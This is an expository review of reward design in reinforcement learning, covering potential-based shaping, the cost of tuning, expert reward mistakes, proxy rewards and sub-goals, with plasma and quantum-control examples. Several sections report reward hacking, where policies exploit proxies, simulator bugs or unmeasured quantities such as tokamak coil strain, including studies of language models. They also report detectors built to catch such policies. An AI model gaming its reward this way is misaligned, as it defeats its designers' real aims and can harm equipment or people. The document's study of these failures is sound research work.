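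Even a perfect potential can fail to help. Müller and Kudenko used $V^*$ as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid and varied the learner's initial estimates of how much each action would earn. The learner learned quickly when the estimates started close to zero, but when they all started at 1 or at −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. If the estimates start too high, every untried action seems better than the best one found so far, so the learner has to try them all. If they start too low, the learner tends to stick with whatever it tried first. Adding a suitable constant to the potential corrects for poor initial estimates, but it can distort the rewards for entering terminal states.

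Müller and Kudenko also describe a problem that comes from short time steps and therefore mostly affects long episodes. When potentials are positive, an improvement earns a positive shaping reward only if it exceeds $\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\Phi(s)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and a potential of 50, that threshold is about 0.5 per step. A plasma controller that acts ten thousand times a second and raises the potential evenly from 50 to 100 over a tenth of a second gains only 0.05 per step. Its first shaping reward is about −0.45, even though it is doing what the designer wants. Doing nothing would earn −0.5, so the shaping reward still favours the right action, but by only about 0.05. When potentials are negative, small steps in the wrong direction can earn a positive shaping reward.

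### How much a rough hint saves

Designers do not need the exact solution. Klassen describes one of Ng and colleagues' tests, in which a program crosses a grid to the opposite corner. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, and the program loses 1 point per step. Ng and colleagues estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, which required knowing the distance and the failure rate but not the best route. They used this estimate as a potential, at full and at half strength. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, such potentials can shorten learning substantially.

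The guarantee that a potential is harmless says nothing about how much it helps. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, finds that theorists have answered the question of safety much more fully than the question of benefit. The most detailed answer so far comes from Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*. They assume that the designer has a rough estimate $\tilde V$ of the optimal value that is correct to within a factor $\beta$:

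$$\tilde V(s)\le V^*(s)\le\beta\,\tilde V(s)$$

Their algorithm explores less where the estimate indicates there is little to gain, and it caps its own estimate of each state's value at $\beta\tilde V(s)$. Once this cap shows that an action cannot be the best one, the algorithm stops taking it and no longer visits states reachable only through that action.

Suppose a maze forks, and the best total reward is 10 on the right and 4 on the left. If $\beta=1.5$, the ceiling for the left side is at most 6, so the learner can soon abandon that side. If $\beta=3$, the ceiling could be as high as 12, and the learner may have to explore the left side thoroughly. A rough hint can therefore rule out options that are much worse than the best one, but it can't separate options of similar value.

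Gupta and colleagues measure learning by its *regret*, the total reward lost during training compared with a perfect policy. Leaving out logarithms and a smaller second term, their bound is

$$\text{Regret}(T)\lesssim H\,\beta\,\tilde V_{\max}\sqrt{|S_{\text{remain}}|\,|A|\,T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of episodes, $H$ their length, $|A|$ the number of actions, $\tilde V_{\max}$ the largest estimate, and $|S_{\text{remain}}|$ the number of states the hint could not rule out. If a hint rules out half the states, the bound guarantees the same average performance after half as many episodes.

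In tests of the algorithm in small mazes, shaping helped most when the program started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end, because the program could then ignore the other half. Shaping helped less when the program started at one end, since all exploration led the same way. Poor estimates did little harm in an open grid, but they slowed learning considerably in the corridors when they fell along the few available paths.

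Gupta and colleagues made their estimates by computing $V^*$ and multiplying it by random factors, so these experiments do not test whether a person could supply the hint. Halconruy (2025), in *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL*, points out that the analysis assumes a sufficiently accurate estimate from the start, and asks how a program could learn one. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) proves a similar bound for a learner whose potential comes from existing records. This could suit tokamaks, which have years of recorded discharges, but those records contain the least data about the states that operators have always avoided.

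As the state space grows, a hint also has to rule out a larger share of the states. In a system of yes-or-no variables, a hint that rules out 99.9% of the states only compensates for adding ten variables, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024. A designer who adds twenty variables needs a hint that rules out all but about one state in a million to keep the number of remaining states constant. Few people could write such a hint without a simple rule that covers most of the states at once. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most studies of potential-based shaping have used grids and systems described by only a few numbers, so tests on larger systems are scarce.

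### When a biased hint works better

Ng and colleagues' guarantee concerns the best possible policy, which a learner with limited data may never find. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2024) argues for the more modest goal of doing at least as well at the task as a policy trained on the hints alone. Its method, HEPO, trains such a policy alongside a second one that learns from the hints plus the true task reward. HEPO gives the task reward more weight when the second policy does worse at the task than the first, and less when it does better. Each policy collects half of the episodes and both learn from all of them, so the comparison needs no extra data.

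They tested it on 29 simulated robot tasks, with five training runs per task for each method. Experts had already heavily engineered the hint rewards that came with the tasks. In the scores below, 0 is the performance of a random policy and 1 is the performance of a policy trained on the hint rewards alone. Each score is an average that excludes the best and worst quarters of the runs.

| What the policy trained on | Task score |
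|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.17 |
| Hints only | 0.98 |
| Weighted sum of task reward and hints | 0.84 |
| Task reward plus potential-based shaping | 0.02 |
| HEPO | 1.13 |

The hints could have led to the wrong behaviour, yet policies trained on them did far better than policies trained on the task itself. Potential-based shaping, the only one of these methods that guarantees an unchanged goal, did worst. Lee and colleagues conclude that the guarantee rarely helps in practice. However, their test put the method at a disadvantage because it used the hint rewards directly as potentials, although experts had written those rewards for a learner to maximise. When the learner receives only the changes in such a reward, most of the guidance cancels out over an episode. The result shows that designers cannot make an existing reward safe by converting it into a potential, but it is weaker evidence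 about potentials designed for the purpose.

The team also asked twelve graduate students to write hints for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. HEPO did better than ordinary training with nine of the twelve resulting rewards, and its average score was 0.94, compared with 0.44 for ordinary training. One student's reward gave the penalty on large actions a weight of 1, while the benchmark's own reward uses 7.5. Ordinary training scored 0.30 with that student's reward, and HEPO scored 1.68. Both methods scored zero with three of the twelve rewards.

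HEPO therefore tolerates badly scaled hints better, but the hints must still reward roughly the right behavior. It is not guaranteed to find the best policy. It also needs a task reward that the learner can sometimes improve, because if the task score stays at zero, there is no way to tell which policy is better. These results come from robot arms and hands, which have much smaller state spaces than a plasma, so they do not establish how well HEPO works on a larger system.

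### The cost of each new attempt

A designer who cannot work out the right weights has to test candidates. A reward with five weights and three candidate values for each has $3^5=243$ combinations, and each combination needs a new training run. Degrave and colleagues' tokamak policies took one to three days to train. At two days per run, testing all the combinations one after another would take 486 days. Chance also affects training, so a careful designer would repeat each run. Five runs per combination, as in the experiments of Tracey and colleagues, would bring the total to 2,430 days, or nearly seven years.

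The number of combinations depends on the number of weights. The EAST reward has ten margins and nine thresholds, so trying three values for each would give more than a billion combinations. The size of the state space and the length of episodes mainly affect the time per run. An and Zhou (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Gate Control*, trained policies in simulation to carry out basic operations on qubits. Training took about 5 hours for a one-qubit operation and 31 hours for a two-qubit operation. At that rate, 243 runs would take about 51 days for one qubit and 314 days for two. The two-qubit task also had more possible actions and longer episodes, so the larger state space explains only part of the difference.

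Training several policies at once shortens the wait but not the total computation, and each of Degrave and colleagues' runs already used 5,000 copies of the simulator. A sensible designer would not test every combination. Changing one weight at a time takes only 11 runs (one for the starting point and two for each weight), or 22 days. This works only if the weights act independently, which the diversion bonus and the other targets on EAST did not.

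Random trials are efficient when only a few weights matter. If two of the five weights must each be set to the right one of three values and the other three hardly matter, one combination in nine is good. Then 26 random trials, or 52 days, have a 95% chance of including a good one. If all five weights matter, only one combination in 243 is good, and about 730 trials are needed for the same chance. A coarse set of values can also miss the best weight if the useful range is as narrow as in Singh and colleagues' hunger-and-thirst experiment.

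Designers can save more time by stopping unpromising runs early, but early results can mislead. The TCV training stalled before the policy learned to divert the plasma, so a rule that stopped runs once they no longer improved would have ended it too soon.

The learner can also tune a setting while it trains, as HEPO does with the weight of the task reward. Gupta and colleagues did the same for $\beta$, letting the algorithm choose among several values according to the rewards it collected. The results were similar to those with a known $\beta$, but got worse as the hints became less accurate. Both methods save the designer the search for one setting, but someone still has to write the hints.

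### States that nobody has checked

In the essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) repeats a second-hand story about a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point above a table. The designer had defined the point relative to the table but had not fixed the table to the floor. The arm learned to hit the table hard enough to knock the table over, and the target happened to land next to the end of the arm. The reward was correct whenever the table was upright, and the designer presumably had not considered any other states.

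The share of states that a person can review shrinks quickly as a system gains variables. An expert who reviewed a million states would cover about 95% of the states in a system with 20 yes-or-no variables, but only about one in a billion with 50 variables.

This comparison exaggerates the problem in one respect, since an expert does not have to judge states one by one. If a reward depends only on the plasma's height, its designer can check the formula for every height with a single graph. But the graph leaves out everything else that can vary. Two plasmas at the same height earn the same reward even if one has the wrong shape or a coil carries too much current. A larger state space contains more differences that a formula with a few terms leaves out, and any of them may matter.

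Most of these states will also never occur. An expert mainly needs to check the ones that the trained policy visits, and can do so by watching it. But those states are known only after training, and changing a weight can lead the next policy to different ones, so each correction requires another training run and another check. The students in Lee and colleagues' study watched videos and studied learning curves between versions of their rewards. Even so, two of the twelve final versions had the wrong sign on the distance term, so the arm earned reward for moving away from the cabinet.

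Designers can also restrict the system to a region they understand, as Degrave and colleagues did with their termination conditions. This makes checking easier, but it stops the policy from finding good solutions outside the region.

### Why rewarding only success does not scale either

A designer could avoid hints altogether and reward only success. Quantum control shows how quickly success can become rare. *Fidelity* measures how close a quantum state is to its target, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an untrained policy produced states of $n$ qubits completely at random. The chance that one of them has a fidelity above $f$ would be

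$$P(\text{fidelity}>f)=(1-f)^{2^n-1}$$

The formula has a geometric explanation. The squared sizes of the $2^n$ amplitudes add up to 1, and for a random state, all combinations with this sum are equally likely. These combinations form a shape with $2^n-1$ dimensions: a line segment for two values, a triangle for three, and so on. If one of the amplitudes belongs to the target state, its squared size is the fidelity. The combinations in which the fidelity exceeds $f$ form a smaller copy of the same shape, with every length multiplied by $1-f$.

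| Qubits | Amplitudes | Chance of fidelity above 0.5 | Chance of fidelity above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.125 | $10^{-3}$ |
| 3 | 8 | 0.008 | $10^{-7}$ |
| 5 | 32 | $5\times10^{-10}$ | $10^{-31}$ |

At a million attempts per second, a random search would need about $3\times10^{17}$ years to reach a fidelity of 0.9 with five qubits. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes success much more likely, but the chance still falls faster than exponentially with the number of qubits.

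Real control pulses do not produce uniformly random states. The system starts in a known state, and short or simple pulses can take it to only a small part of the state space, which may or may not include the target. The calculation therefore illustrates how quickly the target shrinks relative to the whole space, not how long a real policy would take to learn.

An and Zhou's two-qubit experiment shows how badly such a prediction can mislead. Their policy chose one of 16 combinations of control fields at each of 38 steps, which allows about $6\times10^{45}$ sequences. It received no reward until the last step, but still learned within 150,000 episodes. For longer pulses, it found better sequences than three conventional optimisation methods did.

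The reward came only at the end of each episode, but it increased with fidelity. It was $-\log_{10}(1-\text{fidelity})$, which gives 1 for a fidelity of 0.9, 2 for 0.99 and 3 for 0.999. The learner could therefore compare even failed episodes by how close they came. If it had been rewarded only above a fidelity of 0.999, it would have had nothing to compare until its first success. But grading the final result becomes less useful with more qubits. The average fidelity of a random state of $n$ qubits is $1/2^n$, which is 0.25 for two qubits but about 0.001 for ten, where measurement noise can easily hide an improvement.

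An and Zhou expect the exponential growth of the control space to be the main obstacle to using more qubits. In their set-up, each qubit has two control fields with two settings each, so ten qubits would have 20 fields and about a million combinations of settings. Part of this growth comes from how they posed the problem, because their network scores every combination separately. A network that set each field on its own would need only 20 outputs, but it would still have to learn how the fields work together.

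Better exploration helps only up to a point. Gupta and colleagues note that even the best general-purpose methods must, in the worst case, visit every state at least once. Other methods learn more from failures, for example by relabelling a failed episode as a success at reaching the state where it ended.

### When a plain distance is enough

Some enormous state spaces need hardly any tuning. A panel of 50 switches with a single correct setting has about $10^{15}$ states, and a learner rewarded only for the complete setting would need hundreds of trillions of attempts on average. If the reward is the number of correct switches, the learner can find the setting by flipping each switch once and undoing any flip that lowers the score. Doubling the number of switches squares the number of states but only doubles the number of tests.

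The reward for the plasma's height on EXL-50U works for a similar reason. The coils can push the plasma up or down directly, and moving closer to the right height nearly always makes it easier to reach. Irpan gives two examples from simulated robots. A two-part arm is rewarded for being near its target, with a small penalty for effort, and a two-legged robot is rewarded for its speed. Both rewards are short and usually easy to learn from, but they can fail. In one run the arm learned to spin rapidly, and in another the two-legged robot learned to move along on its back.

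A reward based only on distance to the goal fails when the route there passes through states that score no better than the current one. In a maze, the square nearest the exit may be a dead end. Limited plasmas were similar dead ends on EAST and TCV, because improving one further did not lead to a diverted plasma. A large state space has room for more such detours but does not always contain them. A designer therefore needs to know whether each small improvement in the score also brings the system closer to the goal. This takes far less knowledge than the full value function, but it still requires an understanding of the physics.

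## How expert rewards come to favour the wrong behaviour

Some mistakes in a reward are easy to see in a video, such as the wrong sign in two of the students' rewards for the cabinet-opening robot arm. Others are harder to catch because the policy's score climbs and it behaves sensibly in the situations the designer watches. Designers introduce these faults when they tune a reward until the results look good, or when they leave out something that matters. A fault that does little harm with a weak learner can become serious with a stronger one.

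### Tuning by trial and error

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, ten of them in detail, and develops eight sanity checks for rewards. Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum, trained a policy, and adjusted the weights or terms until the policy drove satisfactorily.

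One of the checks compares an imaginary trip in which the car stays parked with one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost everyone would prefer that the car stay parked, but the crash had the higher total under seven of the nine rewards for which the team could calculate both. A reward that adds points for progress at every step can easily produce this result, because the car may gain more points on the way than it loses in the crash.

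Another check asks how often a car could crash before the reward favours staying parked. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give an example in which a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. If a fraction $p$ of trips succeeds, driving and parking are equally good when

$$10\,p-50\,(1-p)=0$$

which gives $p=5/6$. This reward favours driving as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. If each trip is 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 kilometres.

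None of the nine driving rewards required a car to crash less often than the team's rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest of them would have accepted 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.)

Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. In the example above, limiting crashes to one per million kilometres would require a penalty of about a million, 100,000 times the reward for arriving. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so with a penalty that large it might learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. The final reward then matches the real goal, and the smaller penalties before it only help the policy learn.

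Thirteen of the 19 publications also rewarded particular ways of driving, such as staying near the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. Good drivers usually do these things, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. The team studied eight of the thirteen in detail, and none of the eight separated these rewards from the goal or discussed whether they changed the best policy.

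These counts are from 2021 and may not describe current driving research. The practice also extended beyond driving. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

They then watched 30 people design a reward. The participants were mostly doctoral students, and all had research experience or in-depth coursework in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to train a learner to stay fed in a version of Singh and colleagues' hunger-and-thirst grid world. Participants chose the four reward values, a learning algorithm and its settings. The ten best results earned a $10 bonus.

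In 53% of cases, the final reward was wrong for the task, so even a perfect learner would have eaten less than it could. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards were correct, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

One participant's reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for having satisfied only one of the two needs, and 1 for having satisfied both. A learner that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns almost 0.5 per step. Thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. By a rough calculation, a learner that goes back and forth between water and food averages about 0.65 per step if the food is three steps away, so eating is worthwhile. If the food is nine steps away, thirst cuts most trips short and the average falls to about 0.4, so the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat.

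The participant had ranked the four states sensibly. Most of the others did the same, with 83% setting rewards by judging how good each state was. But a learner maximises its total reward over time, so it may earn more by staying in a fairly good state than by travelling to a better one. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards add up.

Participants also fitted their rewards too closely to one training set-up. Booth and colleagues examined 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final choice was correct at least in the easy layouts. They retrained learners on every reward these people had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an earlier reward clearly beat the final one with at least one algorithm. In one case, the learner was not hungry for about 138,000 of a million training steps with an earlier reward, compared with about 1,000 with the final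 one. This definition of overfitting is broad, because participants had no reason to test algorithms they did not plan to use.

A separate experiment without participants gives stronger evidence. The team ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a learner did with a discount factor of 0.99, and again with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. A plasma team that changes its algorithm or discount factor may therefore have to tune its reward again. The grid world is tiny, and professional designers have more than an hour, but they also have far more than four numbers to get right.

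### Quantities missing from the reward

Careful tuning cannot fix a reward that leaves out something important. A policy is free to sacrifice anything that the reward does not measure.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results in machine learning, describes an example from the Lausanne tokamak, based on an interview with Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's lead researchers. The first policy to hold a plasma steady for two seconds used coils that engineers had installed for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists knew not to use the coils this way, but the training did not include that knowledge. They were impressed that it worked, but asked the team not to do it again because they feared that something would break. The team removed the coils from the policy's available actions and retrained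 it, and the new policy controlled the plasma without the strain.

This account is one researcher's recollection, without measurements of the strain. It is consistent with the published reward, which mainly scored the state of the plasma, and the policy had done nothing wrong by that measure.

In one example from quantum computing, the designers spotted a fault in the reward before training. Qubits are prone to errors, so engineers use codes that spread the information in a few *logical* qubits over many physical ones. A program called a decoder then works out which errors have occurred so that they can be corrected. In *Designing Quantum Error Correcting Codes to fit decoders via Reinforcement Learning*, Sella, Pinsler and Heinis (2026) trained a policy that improves such a code by making small changes to it. Their initial idea was to reward a low failure rate, averaged over a range of physical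 error rates.

With this reward alone, a code with no logical qubits would do very well, because it holds no information that an error could damage. The team therefore set a minimum number of logical qubits, $k_{\min}$. For a code with $k$ logical qubits, the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}1-\text{average failure rate} & \text{if } k\ge k_{\min}\\[4pt] \dfrac{k-k_{\min}}{k_{\min}} & \text{if } k<k_{\min}\end{cases}$$

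A code with no logical qubits now earns a reward of −1. For codes with 72 physical qubits, the minimum number of logical qubits was 12, the same as in a good published code.

The repaired reward has a smaller flaw at the other extreme. It still gives some credit to a code with 72 logical qubits on 72 physical ones, which meets the minimum but protects nothing. Sella and colleagues test each code on 50 random samples at each of five error rates, and at the lowest rate about 80% of the samples contain no error. So the useless code would earn about 0.05, by a calculation from their formula, compared with 0.346 for the published code. Any code below the minimum scores lower than 0.05, so a policy could settle on the useless code. To reduce this risk, the team ends each episode after a fixed number of changes and starts the next one from a new random code.

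In both cases the repair depended on specialist knowledge, because a designer without it would have seen only a high score. The physicists recognised a dangerous use of the coils, and Sella and colleagues knew that an empty code cannot fail.

### When a better learner does worse

Suppose 19 cars on a highway slow from 30 to 27 metres per second to let another car merge at 20. The average speed of all 20 cars is then 26.65 metres per second. If the merging car stops on the ramp instead, the others stay at 30 and the average is 28.5. A policy that controls the merging car and is rewarded for average speed gets more reward by leaving it on the ramp.

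Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, observed this behaviour in a traffic simulator, but only with large neural networks. Cars controlled by smaller networks merged as intended. The designer judged success by commute time but rewarded average speed. Average speed was a *proxy reward*, a quantity rewarded because it usually improves along with the designer's own measure. The larger networks produced higher average speeds but longer commutes.

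The team tested nine proxy rewards in four simulated environments: traffic, COVID restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each policy on the proxy and judged it by the designer's measure. They also varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did larger networks do worse on the designer's measure? |
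|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
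| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Yes, gradually |

Performance on the designer's measure fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell abruptly once the network reached a certain size, so the decline was hard to predict from smaller networks. Performance fell with only one of the four rewards that had a badly chosen weight, but with four of the five that added, replaced or omitted a quantity, or measured it in only one place. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest a missing term is more dangerous than an imprecise weight.

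Finer control and longer training also caused problems, as larger networks had. In traffic, finer control of acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but made the designer's measure worse. In Riverraid, with a reward that put too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks did no harm, but long training did. The proxy and the designer's measure improved together at first, then the measure declined while the proxy kept rising.

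Some of these results depend on the goal the researchers chose. In the insulin task, the goal was to minimise the cost to a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, while the proxy reward measured health risk. Larger networks lowered the risk but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall, a trade many patients would consider an improvement. The traffic cases are more convincing because hardly anyone would accept being stuck on a ramp to raise the average speed.

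Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) returned to this set of tests in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* and again found that proxy rewards can lead to policies far from the best. They also note that correcting the reward for only a few transitions between states may be enough to restore good behaviour, which means that a reward can be harmful even when it is correct almost everywhere.

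Recent work on language models supports part of Pan and colleagues' conclusion. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a class of methods that choose among a model's outputs, optimizing a proxy harder either always helps, always hurts, or helps up to one threshold and hurts beyond it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues that showed the third pattern. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size, much like the sudden changes in the traffic simulator.

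In contrast, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models hacked their rewards less, although the rate was still 11.9% for a model with 32 billion parameters and the better reward design. Pretraining may give a large model information about what people want, which could offset its greater ability to exploit a flaw. A plasma controller trained from scratch lacks this information, so Pan and colleagues' experiments are probably the better guide for physical control.

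### What constraints and checks can miss

Designers can catch many of these errors. They can end an episode when the machine reaches an operating limit, as Degrave and colleagues did, or remove a dangerous action from the policy's options. They can also replay a policy in the simulator before using it on the machine. Some of Pan and colleagues' Riverraid policies exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it survived without firing a shot. Anyone watching a replay would notice this. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes of this kind in the published driving rewards, and they think trial and error had probably removed them.

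These methods work best on faults that are obvious or that someone has anticipated. A termination rule for coil current does not limit mechanical strain unless the designer knows how the two are related. If the simulator does not calculate strain, strain will not appear in any replay.

A designer who watches a policy also sees only the situations that come up. In Booth and colleagues' grid world, food and water are in opposite corners in 4 of the 12 possible layouts. A designer who watches three randomly chosen layouts has a 30% chance of seeing none of these four. If a fault affects one plasma discharge in 10,000, a designer needs about 30,000 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing it. Further training makes this worse by steering the policy towards any state where the reward is too high, even if that state was rare in testing.

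Comparing the proxy with the designer's measure on existing data has the same weakness. In most of the cases where Pan and colleagues saw reward hacking, the two were positively correlated. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove how much such a correlation guarantees. Suppose that the correlation is $\rho$ in the situations an old policy visits, and that a new policy raises the average proxy reward by $g$. The designer's measure then changes by at least

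$$\rho\,g-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

Both changes are measured in standard deviations under the old policy. The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how much the two policies differ in the situations they visit. If the new policy visits only situations that made up a fraction $q$ of the old policy's time, and divides its time among them in the same proportions as the old policy did, then $\chi^2=1/q-1$.

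With a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy gain of 2, the designer's measure is sure to improve by at least 0.1 if the new policy concentrates on 5% of the old situations, but could fall by as much as 1.1 if it concentrates on 2%. These are worst cases, and the real outcome may be much better. The formula applies only while the new policy stays within situations that the old one visited, and outside them even a perfect correlation doesn't guarantee that the designer's measure will improve.

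Automatic monitoring has had mixed results. Pan and colleagues built detectors that compare a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one. They measured how often a detector gave a higher alarm score to a randomly chosen bad policy than to a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%. The best result was 89%, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

A designer can also test the reward before training anything. Muslimani and colleagues ask a person to rank several behaviours, then measure how well the reward's ranking agrees, from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order. In a study with 11 practitioners, having this score raised their success rate in picking rewards that trained good policies by 41%, compared with reading the reward functions alone. The test could expose a reward that ranks a crash above a parked car, but only if someone lists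 both. Similarly, a physicist would have had to imagine the coils being used for the wrong purpose before that behaviour could be listed.

Liu and colleagues instead consider every designer's measure consistent with the known correlation, and train the policy against the one on which it scores worst. This discourages the policy from moving far from a trusted one. In their tests, it gave better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalises such moves directly. Like a termination condition, this training can keep the policy from finding good solutions in unfamiliar states.

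## Sub-goals chosen by people: what they speed up and what they rule out

When a person chooses a sub-goal, they influence which solutions the policy will try. A sub-goal on the way to a good solution can make training much shorter, but a poorly chosen one may cause the policy to end up with a worse solution than it could have found without help.

Designers use sub-goals in four main ways. They can give the learner a bonus for reaching each one. *Exploration via Cost-Aware Subgoal Design* (Wang, Poloczek and Jiang, 2019) gives each sub-goal its own potential-based bonus and adds a counter to the state, so that the bonus always encourages progress towards the next sub-goal on the list. Designers can also train a separate policy for each stage and a higher-level policy to choose between them. They can set a *curriculum*, a series of tasks of rising difficulty. Or they can start some training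 episodes part-way through the task, so that the learner practises the later stages without completing the earlier ones first.

### Why splitting a task helps

Suppose a task has $k$ stages and an untrained policy completes each one by luck with probability $p$. If the reward comes only at the end, an episode succeeds with probability $p^k$, so the first success takes $1/p^k$ episodes on average. If the learner also receives a reward after each stage and can then repeat what worked, it needs about $1/p$ episodes per stage, or $k/p$ in total. With $p=0.01$ and three stages, that is 300 episodes instead of a million. With four stages, it is 400 instead of 100 million.

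This calculation assumes that the learner repeats earlier stages reliably and that every way of finishing a stage is an equally good start for the next. It also compares sub-goals with a blind search. A learner whose reward already rises as it gets closer to the goal has less to gain from sub-goals.

### Sub-goals from people without special training

Okudo and Yamada asked ten people to mark two sub-goals in each of two navigation tasks. In one, the learner crosses a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. In the other, it pushes a ball around obstacles to a target. For another task, in which a robot arm picks up a box and carries it to a target, five people with no computer science background watched a video of failed attempts and described in words how they would teach the arm. All five chose the same sub-goals: move the gripper to where it can grasp the box, then grasp it.

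The learner's potential rose by a fixed amount with each sub-goal it reached. The table shows how much training the learner needed to reach a given standard, measured in episodes for the navigation tasks and in epochs (larger blocks of training) for the arm.

| Task and standard | Human sub-goals | Random sub-goals | No sub-goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, goal within 50 steps | 35.9 | 37.7 | 53.9 |
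| Ball, target within 1,000 steps | 63.7 | 72.4 | 101 |
| Robot arm, 60% success | 75.1 | 175 | 110 |

Human sub-goals cut training by about a third in every task, but the improvement over no sub-goals was statistically significant only for the ball. A companion study, *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021), used potentials that the program learned during training and found a significant improvement in both navigation tasks. The evidence for the robot arm is weaker because it comes from only a few training runs.

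In the four-rooms task, about 65% of randomly chosen states were on a best route, so random sub-goals worked almost as well as human ones. The share was about 20% in the ball task and zero in the robot-arm task. The arm learned more slowly with random sub-goals than with none, but the difference was not significant. In larger state spaces, a smaller share of states will usually lie on a good route, which increases both the benefit of a good human choice and the harm of a bad one.

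The designers also had to tune the size of the bonus. In both navigation tasks, the best bonus was a hundredth of the reward for reaching the goal. In the four-rooms task, a bonus as large as the goal reward made learning worse.

*Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues, 2023) uses human sub-goals in longer tasks. In a simulated 3D world, an agent has to find an object of the right colour, place it on a sensor to open a gate, and collect an apple. The team recorded pairs of people, one typing instructions and the other carrying them out. They trained a low-level policy to follow such instructions, froze it, and then trained a high-level policy to issue a new instruction every eight steps.

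A single policy trained on the same recordings learned the two easier tasks but not the two harder ones. The two-level system learned all four. People supplied its sub-goals, but it had to learn when to use each one. Its high-level policy needed both the human instructions and the task reward, and learned none of the tasks with only one of them. It issued "Drop it" more often in the harder tasks, possibly to correct mistakes by the low-level policy.

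### Rising fidelity thresholds in quantum control

In *Curriculum-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Control*, Ma, Dong and colleagues (2020) trained policies to steer simulated quantum systems to a target state. An episode ends as soon as the policy reaches the current fidelity threshold, and after 2,000 successes the program raises the threshold. It then keeps earlier experience for further training and increases the policy's exploration again.

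Ma and colleagues did not use particular quantum states as sub-goals because many routes lead to the same final fidelity. A fidelity threshold of 0.9 excludes none of these routes, because fidelity changes continuously and any route from a low fidelity to 0.999 must pass through 0.9. The learner may still get stuck on pulses that reach 0.9 quickly but lead no further.

Ma and colleagues set the thresholds in advance in some experiments, going from 0.9 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01 or 0.02 and then to 0.999 in steps of 0.001. In others, the program set them adaptively, starting at 0.9 and then using the median fidelity from the previous task as the next threshold. They used fixed thresholds for two qubits, and for three qubits with a single starting state. They used adaptive thresholds for three qubits with varied starting states, and for three- and four-level systems that interact with their surroundings.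 Since the tasks differed, these results do not show which method is better.

With two qubits, the curriculum reached about the same fidelity as ordinary reinforcement learning but needed fewer control pulses. One solution reached a fidelity of 0.9999 with 13 of the 40 permitted pulses. With three qubits and varied starting states, the curriculum also reached a much higher fidelity than the ordinary learners, which never got above 0.99. Sub-goals therefore helped more on the harder problem, though three qubits is still a very small system. A conventional method that follows the gradient of the fidelity did slightly better than the curriculum with two qubits and about as well with three.

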